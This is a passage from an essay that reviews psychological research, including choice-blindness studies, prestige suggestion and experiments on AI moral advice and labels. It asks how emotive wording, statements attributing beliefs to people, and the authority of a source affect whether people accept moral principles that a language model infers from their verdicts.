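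People rarely reframe arguments without prompting. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite two studies in which fewer than 10 per cent of participants appealed to their opponents' values when writing to persuade them. In their own study, 249 American liberals had to choose a message on the environment for a conservative audience, and 73 per cent picked the one framed in conservative terms. They chose it mostly because they thought it would be more effective, while those who rejected it wanted to be true to their own values. A single instruction from a developer could make a language model reframe principles for every user.

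### Whether emotive words beg the question

A moral principle can assume what it is meant to establish, much as an argument does when it begs the question. Hardly anyone will disagree that "betraying a trust is wrong", because "betraying" already implies that the act is wrong. "Breaking a confidence is wrong" avoids this by describing the act in neutral terms before calling it wrong. Suppose the woman calls a disclosure a betrayal only when she thinks it wrong. She can then accept the principle about betrayal whatever she thinks of the five cases, so we can't infer her view of them from her acceptance. If she and a friend disagree about the man who reports the fraud, they can both accept the principle and disagree about whether he betrayed anyone.

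Grounded Constitutional AI has produced a principle with emotive wording, which is against "vile or unethical responses". Few people want vile responses, but people disagree about which responses are vile.

A word limit like the one in Inverse Constitutional AI makes the problem worse, because a thick term is usually shorter than a plain description of the act.

Stevenson would not have regarded emotive influence as a fault in itself. He thought that moral language is mainly used to influence attitudes, and "wrong" has emotive meaning too, so a principle with no emotive meaning would not be a moral principle. He also saw nothing shameful in persuasion. A moving description of poverty may lead an unsympathetic person to care about the poor when more facts would not.

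However, Stevenson was describing conversations. He thought that an emotive word usually does little more than start an exchange of reasons, that people resolve disagreements mainly through those reasons, and that the other person can easily answer back. Someone who reads a principle on a screen and clicks "agree" sees the emotive word without that exchange, so the complaint about "betrayal" is stronger in this setting than in ordinary argument.

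The best reply to the complaint is that neutral words can also mislead. A euphemism is a mild expression for something unpleasant, and it often leaves out the facts that make the thing unpleasant. "Collateral damage" leaves out that civilians died. If we say that the friend in the woman's third example "passed on information", we leave out that it was a secret and that he told it for fun. Someone could accept a principle permitting "enhanced interrogation" and be horrified to learn that it permits torture. The harsh word "torture" is more accurate here, and replacing it would make that person's acceptance less informed.

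The more technical word is sometimes the harsher one. Capraro and Vanzo cite an experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer at a cost to both. Players rejected fewer offers when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction" than when they called it "costly punishment", probably because "punishment" implies that the other player deserves it, while "payoff reduction" just sounds like doing harm.

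Both the complaint and the reply are partly right, because a thick term can convey a relevant fact and also condemn the act. We can often separate the fact from the condemnation by replacing the term with the facts that are supposed to justify it. "Betraying a friend" might become "telling others what a friend told you in confidence, against his wishes and for your own benefit". If the woman still thinks this is wrong, the word was pointing to something she cares about. If she no longer agrees, either the word was influencing her or the replacement left out a fact that matters to her, and the model should ask which.

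This test has limits. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fully separate a thick term's description from its evaluation, because we can't tell which new cases count as cruel or disloyal without some understanding of why people condemn them. If they are right, every replacement will misclassify a few cases. But an imperfect replacement can still be useful. The friend who reports the fraud goes against the man's wishes by telling others what he heard in confidence, but he doesn't do it for his own benefit. Once the principle mentions these facts, the woman can decide which matter to her.

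## Telling people that the principle is theirs

A model can present the harm principle to the woman with the five confidences as a claim to consider, or it can begin with "You believe that...", which could mean three different things.

| What "You believe that..." could mean | Fuller wording | Is it true of the harm principle? |
|---|---|---|
| A report of what she said | "You told me that breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm." | No. She judged five cases and never stated a principle. |
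| An inference from her judgments | "Your five verdicts fit the principle that..." | Yes. |
| An invitation to adopt the principle | "Would you accept the principle that...?" | An invitation is neither true nor false. |

Only the inference is true of an induced principle, and it is weaker than "You believe that..." makes it sound. The woman may have been applying the harm principle without ever putting it into words, much as children follow rules of grammar that they can't state. But she may equally have been applying the protection principle. Each principle predicts all five of her verdicts with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

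P(harm | verdicts) / P(protection | verdicts) = P(harm) / P(protection),

where P(harm) is the probability, before anyone sees her verdicts, that she applies the harm principle. Her verdicts leave the odds between the two principles exactly where they were. A model could begin "You believe that..." with either one and cite the same evidence. Since the principles disagree about the friend who reports the fraud, at least one of these statements would be false, and both might be.

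### The reversed moral survey

The best-known evidence on telling people what they think comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an answer presented as theirs is not the one they gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to fill in a survey on a clipboard. One group of 81 rated twelve moral principles from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). The other 79 rated twelve current issues to which such principles apply. For example, one principle was that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare, and the matching issue was whether to forbid large-scale government surveillance of email meant to fight crime and terrorism.

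The survey used a trick to reverse some of the participants' answers. A slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page, showed some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. Their ratings stayed in place, so someone who had marked 8 for forbidding surveillance now seemed to have marked 8 for permitting it. The experimenter asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. After each reading, the experimenter summed up with "so you do agree that...?" or "so you don't agree that...?", which is a spoken form of "You believe that...".

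Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if participants objected when they read it, or said in the interview afterwards that something had felt wrong. They left out answers at the neutral midpoint, which a reversal does not change.

| Statements | Corrected at once (per cent) | Claimed afterwards (per cent) | Total (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8 | 10.6 | 44.4 |
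| Concrete issues | 48.6 | 1.4 | 50.0 |

In all, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. This is higher than the share of reversals that people missed, because most participants had two chances to miss one. Those who objected nearly always assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

People did not miss reliably more reversals of abstract principles than of concrete issues, although the researchers had expected them to. They did correct more of the concrete issues on the spot, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for politically active participants, who were especially alert to reversals of current issues.

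Most of the missed reversals involved opinions that were more than lukewarm. On average, they moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants corrected more reversals of stronger ratings, but still missed 31.4 per cent of the reversals of the most extreme ratings, 1 and 9. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions did no better than others.

Three raters, who did not know the participants' original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and judged which position each one supported. For 53 per cent of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation argued for the opposite of the participant's original view.

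These results deserve somewhat less weight because several reversed statements were not strict negations of the originals. One original statement was that what is morally permissible ought to be similar in different societies, and its reversal was that it ought to vary. Someone who thinks that neither similarity nor variety is desirable in itself could consistently disagree with both. If the trick turned her disagreement with the first into disagreement with the second, she had nothing to correct. But nobody could consistently agree with both, so this flaw does not account for participants who had agreed with a statement and then defended its opposite.

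### False attribution and honest paraphrase

Hall and colleagues tested what happens when an experimenter attributes to people the opposite of what they said. By contrast, an honest statement from a model that begins "Your verdicts fit the principle that..." describes a real pattern in a person's answers. The survey also can't show whether attributing a principle to people makes them more likely to accept it, because it had no comparison group that saw the same principle without the attribution. Hall and colleagues counted a failure to object as acceptance and did not ask anyone to rate the reversed statements afresh.

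The survey suggests that people are poor at catching false attributions, and these may be even harder to catch when the principle is induced. Participants in the park could compare the sheet with their memory of an answer they had given minutes earlier. The woman has never answered a question about the harm principle, so she has nothing to compare it with. Strictly speaking, she can't be choice-blind about the principle, though she could be about her verdicts. The model might mistakenly record that she thought the teacher acted wrongly, for example, and write a principle to match. Listing her verdicts beside the principle would give her a chance to spot the error, but the survey suggests she could easily miss it.

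Systems such as Grounded Constitutional AI learn from people's choices between chatbot answers, and similar mistakes could affect those choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers in each of 20 trials. In four of the trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. They did not object to 91 per cent of these swaps.

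This figure is not comparable with those from the park. Wu counted a swap as detected only if participants explicitly wrote in their justification that the answer was not the one they had chosen, so criticising the answer was not enough. By a looser standard, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text and had no moral view of their own at stake.

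The justifications are more troubling for a system that collects reasons. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting him with the planet Venus. When the page displayed the other answer instead, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Principles that a model induced from such reasons would explain a choice the participant had not made.

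People may retain some sense that an answer attributed to them is not theirs, even when they don't correct it. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. For 2,472 people, the software moved two answers just across the midpoint of a scale. Participants then said how confident they were in each answer and whether they would like to change it.

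Participants did not correct 55 per cent of the answers that the software had reversed. Their confidence in these averaged 74.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 80.4 for similar answers that the software had not altered. They were much better at noticing reversals of views they held strongly, but those reversals moved their answers further and so may have been easier to see.

At the end of the survey, participants read that their answers put them closer to the candidate they did *not* intend to vote for. About 5 per cent then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent in a group whose answers had stayed the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier Swedish experiment found changes in voting intention, so the evidence is mixed. People may accept an opinion attributed to them on one issue without giving up a settled commitment such as a vote. If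 so, attribution, like rewording, would probably have most influence on unfamiliar cases such as the fraud.

### Selective laziness

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used the opposite trick in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, telling people that their own words were someone else's. In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an argument for it. They then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer and what the researchers described as another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds.

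In one problem, the researchers had switched the labels, presenting the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's and a different answer as the participant's. A second experiment repeated this with 174 people. The table covers those who did not notice the switch.

| Share who rejected their own argument (per cent) | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 58 |
| Those whose original answer was wrong | 66 | 69 |
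| Those whose original answer was right | 41 | 43 |

People were therefore quite good at telling their own bad arguments from their good ones when they thought a stranger had written them, but they were much less critical while writing them. In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. Only 22 per cent of those who later missed the switch changed their answer at this stage, and they were no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness, because people check other people's arguments more carefully than their own.

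After the researchers explained the trick, 53 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 46 per cent in the second said they had noticed it. The researchers excluded them, which was reasonable because someone who recognises her own argument is not judging it as a stranger's. But people who had answered correctly were more likely to say they had noticed (64 compared with 41 per cent in the first experiment, and 61 compared with 30 per cent in the second). Wrong answers, and arguments that deserved rejection, were therefore more common among the remaining participants than in the full group.

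We can estimate how much this matters. About 53 per cent of everyone in the first experiment answered the altered problem correctly. If the excluded participants would have rejected right and wrong arguments at the same rates as the others, the overall rate would have been

0.53 × 41 + 0.47 × 66 ≈ 53 per cent,

compared with the reported 56. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 54 per cent instead of 58. The excess of wrong answers thus makes little difference, but those who noticed may also have had better memories or thought harder about their arguments, and the calculation can't correct for that. On the other hand, only about a third of them could say which problem the researchers had altered, so the exclusions probably removed some people who had been fooled.

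A bigger problem is that the switch changed two things at once. Participants were told that the argument came from someone else and that they had given a different answer, so the argument contradicted what they took to be their own view. People generally scrutinize arguments more when they reject the conclusion. The experiments can't show how much of the extra scrutiny came from the supposed author and how much from the supposed disagreement.

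"You believe that..." also combines the two, because it tells the woman both that the principle is hers and that she agrees with it. But the usual alternative is to present the principle without saying whose it is or telling her that she rejects it. The difference between those two wordings is probably smaller than the one Trouche and colleagues created. Their problems also had right answers, so we can say that more scrutiny was better. With a moral principle, we can't easily check whether the people who reject it are right.

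### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

In the late 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a profile supposedly based on it. All the profiles were identical, and Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book. On average, the students rated their profiles' accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. The tendency to accept vague descriptions as personally accurate is now known as the Forer effect.

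"You believe that preventing harm can outweigh privacy" could work in the same way. People readily agree with abstract statements, and "You believe that..." makes the statement sound like a finding about them in particular. The woman might be impressed by how well the model seems to understand her, although the same sentence would fit the friend who disagrees with her about all five confidences.

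The natural check is to give people a description unrelated to them and see how highly they rate it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) came close to this in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a chatbot about their daily lives for about a month. A language model then answered questions in each participant's name, including some that participants had written, such as what love means to them. It based one answer on the chats, another on the participant's responses to a standard values questionnaire, a third on random values, and a fourth on the opposite of the participant's apparent views. Participants rated the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing which was which.

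| Basis of the answer | Mean rating on participants' own questions |
|---|---|
| Chats | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.27 |

Answers built on random values scored slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and some participants explained that these answers were general enough to suit any values. A rating of 3.7 is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model has understood someone. Using the chats raised the rating by more than a point, though some of the gain came from style. Participants often remarked that the model had copied their tone, and the researchers acknowledge that a response could sound like someone while misstating that person's values.

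An experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues gives more reason to trust people's judgment. Besides asking people to affirm or remove inferences, they had some participants compare predictions from two models, one built on ten named dimensions such as privacy and the other on ten random ones. Participants rated the first model's predictions as more accurate, and they were, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The predictions were about specific choices, so participants could compare them with what they would choose themselves. A vague principle is harder to check this way, which is another reason for a model to spell out what a principle implies about the fraud.

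### Finding out what one thinks

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. Someone who notices she has turned down three parties in a row may conclude that she doesn't enjoy parties. If the theory is right, a model that reads the woman's verdicts uses the same kind of evidence she would use herself.

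An attribution could therefore also create the belief it is meant to describe. Suppose she has no view about the fraud and reads a model's inference that she believes the harm principle. She may see that her past verdicts fit the principle and conclude that she has believed it all along. She would then approve of the friend who reports the fraud, and her new verdict would seem to confirm the inference. If the model had attributed the protection principle to her, she might have condemned him and seemed to confirm that attribution instead.

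Yun and colleagues observed something like this when participants compared their own account of their values with a model's. Each participant answered the 57 questions of the values questionnaire, and the model answered them on the participant's behalf using only the chats. On a six-point scale, 63.6 per cent of the model's answers were within one point of the participant's. This is only moderately impressive, since two answers picked at random would be that close 44 per cent of the time, and more often if people's answers cluster, as they usually do. When participants compared charts of their values without knowing the source of each, 15 preferred the chart drawn from their own answers and five preferred the one drawn from the model's.

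Participants then read the model's reasons for each answer. The model had written these in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, which attributes a view to the participant even more strongly than "You believe that..." does. Participants' reactions varied.

- One man had given the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and after reading this he decided that the model was right and he just didn't think about it.
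- A woman had given caring for nature 5, and the model gave it 2. She thought this was fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it.
- Another woman realised that she had misread some of the questions and that the model had read them correctly.
- A fourth participant kept to her own answer. The model had inferred from her remarks about embarrassment that avoiding shame was very important to her, but she said she didn't much care what others thought.

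Yun and colleagues regard the first reaction as automation bias, meaning excessive trust in an automated system's output. They are probably right, because few people discuss national security with a chatbot that asks about their day, so his silence was very weak evidence. But the second and third participants seem to have learned something true. The study has no independent measure of anyone's values, so it can't show how often the explanations improved people's self-knowledge and how often they distorted it. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but persuasive explanations could have produced that result even if they were inaccurate. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through personal and professional contacts.

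### Whether a model should say "You believe"

The best argument for attribution is that it gives people relevant evidence. The woman may never have noticed that every disclosure she approved of prevented serious harm. Learning this gives her a reason to take the harm principle seriously, which she wouldn't have if the principle were presented as an anonymous opinion. Reflective equilibrium also requires her to compare principles with her own judgments, which she can't do well unless someone points out how they are related.

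Her reaction can in turn help the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that participants' feedback on inferences improved predictions most when the system had data on only a few of their choices, and less as choices accumulated. The woman has given only five verdicts, so correcting the model would help most at this stage. But the system in that study presented its inferences as provisional, whereas "You believe that..." states one as a fact.

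The argument against attributing a principle to people is that they look less carefully at what they take to be their own view. To reject "You believe that...", the woman has to tell the model that it is wrong about her or suspect that her judgments are inconsistent. If the model stated the principle without attributing it to her, she could reject it without doing either. But the evidence for this worry is indirect, because none of these experiments presented the same moral principle with and without an attribution.

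The first argument does not really support the words "You believe that...". The useful evidence is that her verdicts fit the principle, and a model can tell her so directly: "Your five verdicts fit the principle that breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm and otherwise wrong." She can check this claim. A model should add that her verdicts also fit the protection principle, that the two principles give different verdicts on the fraud, and that she may accept either or neither. "You believe that..." adds the claim that she already holds one principle and not the other, which her verdicts do not support. The longer wording could still make her less critical of the principle, since it also connects the principle with her, but it at least shows her where to look for a mistake.

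An experiment could measure both effects. Half the participants would see a principle inferred from their own verdicts, and half would see one inferred from the verdicts of a stranger who had judged some of the cases differently. Within each half, some would see the principle labelled "You believe that..." and the rest would see the principle alone. Suppose the label raised acceptance of people's own principles from 60 to 75 per cent. If it also raised acceptance of strangers' principles from 40 to 55 per cent, people would be accepting whatever principle they were told was theirs. If acceptance of strangers' principles stayed at 40 per cent, the label would more likely be prompting people to compare the principle with their own verdicts.

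## The authority of whoever presents the principle

The woman with the five confidences may be more willing to accept the harm principle if she reads that "ethicists agree" with it than if a stranger presents it. Information like this about the source can suggest that the presenter has any of three qualities. Actual expertise means being right about a subject more often than most people, or understanding it better. Apparent expertise consists of the signs people use to judge expertise, such as a doctorate or fluent, confident prose. Social standing is the respect or power someone has for any reason, including money and fame.

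A presenter can have expertise, standing or writing skill without having the other two. A nurse who has thought hard about confidentiality for thirty years may have no title and write badly, while her hospital's chief executive may have great standing and no particular insight into ethics. Only expertise makes a presenter's endorsement good evidence for a principle, but a reader usually sees only the presenter's standing and writing skill.

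### Jefferson, Lenin and a little rebellion

Psychologists in the 1930s called the influence of a respected name "prestige suggestion". In an experiment Lorge and Curtiss published in 1936, participants rated their agreement with 50 quotations on political and economic questions. Two public figures' names followed each quotation, and participants guessed which one was the author. About a month later, they rated the quotations again with a single name attached. They tended to agree more with a statement when it was attributed to someone whose political opinions they respected.

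Muzafer Sherif found something similar with literature in *An Experimental Study of Stereotypes*. His students ranked prose passages by quality and placed those with admired authors' names attached higher, although one author had written them all.

Lorge concluded that people judged the same statement differently when it was credited to a different author. Solomon Asch replied in 1948 that changing the author changes what people take the statement to mean, so they are no longer judging the same thing. His best-known example is a line by Thomas Jefferson, "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Asch told some students that Jefferson had written it and others that Lenin had, and asked them what it meant. Students who thought it was Jefferson's tended to take "rebellion" to mean political agitation, while those who thought it was Lenin's tended to take it to mean revolution. Someone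 could sensibly favour political agitation but oppose revolution.

Another passage declared that the old capitalism of low wages and resistance to unions was gone forever. Students who thought a union leader wrote it took it as a resolve to defend what workers had won, while those who thought the president of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote it took it as a policy for enlightened business.

Asch's reply affects which wordings count as equivalent, because the verdicts a reader draws from a principle depend on how she understands its words. Suppose the woman reads that breaking a confidence is right "when it prevents serious harm". If a doctors' association presents the principle, she may think of injury and illness. If a police force presents it, she may include theft, and then the principle implies that the friend was right to report the fraud. She could accept the principle from one and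 reject it from the other without contradicting herself, even though every word is the same, so the difference would not be a framing effect.

A researcher can check for reinterpretation by asking people what the principle implies about the fraud before asking whether they accept the principle. If the presenter affects their acceptance but not their answers about the fraud, reinterpretation is a less likely explanation.

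Asch showed that a name can change how people read a statement, but he explained Sherif's result differently. The passages were so alike that students had little to judge them by except the names, and they may have tried to guess which ones they were expected to like. The same could easily happen to someone who sees two similar principles and notices that a university endorses one.

### Trust in the source of an argument

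Distrust of a presenter may not last. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but did so less over time, as they tended to separate the content from its source. A person who rejects a principle because of the company behind it might therefore find it more acceptable a month later, when she remembers the principle but not the company.

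Trust may matter less when a claim comes with an argument. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument. They also predict that listeners who put in the same effort will judge the argument the same way, whoever offers it. A mathematical proof convinces a competent audience even if its author is untrustworthy. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which trust in the source "did not seem to affect" how people evaluated equally strong arguments.

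*Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) describes four experiments on arguments whose conclusions follow necessarily from their premises. Participants' confidence in an answer did not affect how they evaluated an argument against it, but their trust in the argument's source sometimes did.

Few moral arguments are proofs, so we should expect trust to matter more in ethics than in fields that rely on proof. Herne, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Force of the Argument Source*, found that a source's partiality influences how people evaluate political arguments. Being influenced by the source need not be a mistake. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional accounts of argument leave out the source's reliability, and they use probability theory to explain why it can be relevant. For example,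 an argument for warning the patient's brother might include the claim that treatment usually works, and most readers would have to take somebody's word for that.

A bare principle comes with no argument at all, so the presenter's endorsement may be the only new evidence the reader gets. Let *H* be the claim that the principle is correct. By Bayes' rule, learning that the presenter endorses it multiplies the odds of *H* by

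P(endorses | *H*) / P(endorses | not *H*).

If a presenter endorses 80 per cent of correct principles and 20 per cent of incorrect ones, a ratio of four to one, a reader who initially gave the principle a 50 per cent chance of being correct should raise that to 80 per cent after the endorsement. If the presenter endorses 80 per cent of both kinds, the ratio is one and the endorsement should not change her estimate. How much an endorsement should count therefore depends on the presenter's reliability. But if the presenter points out that none of the disclosures she condemned prevented serious harm, she can check this herself without trusting the presenter.

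When a model induces a principle from a person's verdicts, it writes whatever fits those verdicts, whether or not the principle is correct. This makes it close to the presenter who endorses 80 per cent of both correct and incorrect principles. However knowledgeable the model is, the fact that it wrote the principle gives the person almost no reason to believe it beyond her own verdicts.

### Perceived moral expertise

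People often think highly of moral advice from language models. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those written by university students, which is not a very demanding comparison. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the model's style.

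*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 such dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. Scientific American reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, advised treating such findings skeptically because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

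The paper's title refers only to *perceived* expertise. Raters probably can't reliably tell which answer to a hard dilemma is best, since people who could would have little need for an ethicist. Their ratings show that the advice appealed to them, but it may have done so because it was good, because it was clear and polite, or because it agreed with what they already thought.

Experts' ratings are somewhat better evidence. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 and Appiah on twenty dilemmas from the same column, all published after the model's release. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that the styles would match. The raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, none of whom knew the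 source of the advice. Their usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and Appiah. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time.

The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only eleven experts made these choices, and the interval around that figure is wide enough to allow a clear preference either way. Even a firm preference among experts would not establish that a model is reliable about moral principles, because a useful reply to someone's letter does more than state the right verdict. These studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may well score higher, but higher scores of this kind would not narrow the gap between apparent and actual expertise.

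### Labels on AI-written messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a message persuades people less when they are told that an AI wrote it. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

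Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more), and by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label. About nine in ten or more of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. When the researchers excluded those who did not believe it, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063).

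The study therefore rules out a large effect of the label but not a modest one. A loss of 2.89 points would be about 30 per cent of the average effect. Both labels also mentioned expertise, so the comparison tests whether people prefer human experts to AI ones, not whether expertise matters. The messages were also full of evidence and expert endorsements, which gave readers something to weigh besides the author. Gallegos and colleagues themselves suggest that a factual style may protect a message from the effect of its label, a protection that a bare principle lacks.

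Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as an AI's, especially compared with arguments labelled as a human expert's. In another, people thought less of the source once they knew it was an AI, but they rated its advice no lower and were just as willing to use it.

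Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers measure different things. People may say that an argument is less persuasive, or its author less competent, and still change their minds as much as anyone else.

Meincke and colleagues found that labels did affect which advice people thought more useful. They divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five of the dilemmas.

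| What participants saw | Chose the AI (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4 |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8 |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7 |

The large rise between the first two rows is hard to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather ask, and the second said which advice was more useful. The last two rows are a clean test of naming the sources, since both groups compared the same texts and answered the same question. Naming them reduced the share who chose the AI by about seven percentage points.

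In four dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after seeing its advice than before. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and the human expert had given a clear instruction while the AI had been more abstract. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an abstract style, which makes a principle easy to agree with, may be a disadvantage when people want help with a decision.

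We should be more cautious about studies that only ask people to guess who wrote something. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians could not tell GPT-4's psychological advice from that of experts in a Swedish newspaper column. They rated advice more highly when they thought an expert had written it. They may have been biased towards experts, but they may equally have guessed that the good answers came from experts. Randomly assigned labels, like those in the American policy study, avoid this ambiguity.

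### Advice with and without reasons

The experiments most relevant to moral principles vary both the adviser and the moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three of these, all with British participants and everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

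In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants read that the author was a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous, but the label had no significant effect on how much the advice influenced their answers.

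This is only weak evidence that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The estimated difference between them was about 2 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the true difference could be nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

The second experiment is more convincing. Its 490 participants judged six dilemmas and then put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. It told one participant who was worried about lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the competent version's at 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on one of the six dilemmas, and participants judged that dilemma again.

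Selfish and generous advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been competent, and about 29 points apart when it had been useless. This difference could easily be chance, but by the usual calculation a good record added at most about 5 points to the influence of the advice. Participants had excellent evidence that the useless version was a bad adviser, but that evidence made little or no difference to whether they followed its next recommendation.

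The third experiment tested whether the reasons in the advice had convinced people. All 663 participants received selfish advice from a competent AdviceAI. One group read the recommendation with the reasons used before, and another read it with only a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

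People who read no reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, and those who read good reasons did not move significantly further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". They cite a separate study by Krügel and colleagues, which used a dilemma about sacrificing one person for others and also found that a short justification made no difference.

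The conclusion may be slightly too strong. People given a recommendation with good reasons or with none moved their answers by 8.4 points on average. If the two groups were about equal in size, people moved about 10 points with good reasons and 7 with none. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 9 points in final answers, so they could have missed a small effect of giving reasons. Also, no group reread the dilemma without a recommendation, so some of those 7 points may have come from people reconsidering on their own.

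Even so, a bare recommendation probably accounted for most of the effect. This is worrying for anyone who wants to learn from a person's acceptance of a bare principle. "Breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm and otherwise wrong" contains nothing absurd that would make a reader wary. But the experiments concerned verdicts on single cases, and people may be more careful about a rule they will have to apply again.

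People may not give a source the weight it deserves, so the presenter's record could matter this little even if a bare claim ought to depend on its source. The second experiment also gave reasons with the advice, so it didn't test bare claims. To see whether people treat those more carefully, researchers would have to have a good and a bad adviser present the same principle without reasons.

### Showing people an AI's values

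Readers can know that an AI wrote a principle without knowing what the AI tends to favour. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed people what GPT-4o tends to favour. They took 15 questions on social matters, trust, security and religion from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. They asked GPT-4o each question at least ten times and plotted its typical answers in a bar chart.

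The 76 American and 73 Indian participants each wrote two short texts, on topics such as a favourite food or holiday, while an AI suggested wording. One group saw no chart, and a second saw the chart before writing. A third answered the same questions themselves before seeing the chart, and a fourth saw the AI's answers next to their own.

On average, seeing the AI's values reduced the AI's share of the final text by 20 per cent. Participants' texts became more distinctive only when they saw the chart without the direct comparison. Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison to have the strongest effect, because it makes differences easy to see.

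Each group had at most 40 people, so these results need repeating. They also don't show that people were rejecting the AI's values, because most of its suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart. The chart may simply have reminded participants that they had something of their own to say. A chart about an unrelated topic would have been a useful comparison. Writing about a favourite holiday is also very different from accepting a moral principle.

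Still, the idea is promising for principles because a presenter's leanings are relevant evidence. Knowing that a model usually favours disclosure over privacy would give the woman a reason to ask why it had offered her the harm principle and not the protection principle, whereas the label "written by an AI" would not.

### Moral deference

The evidence so far concerns what people do, but whether they *should* accept a moral claim on someone's authority is a philosophical question. Moral deference is believing a moral claim because someone else asserts it, without relying on one's own understanding of the reasons for it. Deference can also be partial, when the other person's word is one reason among several.

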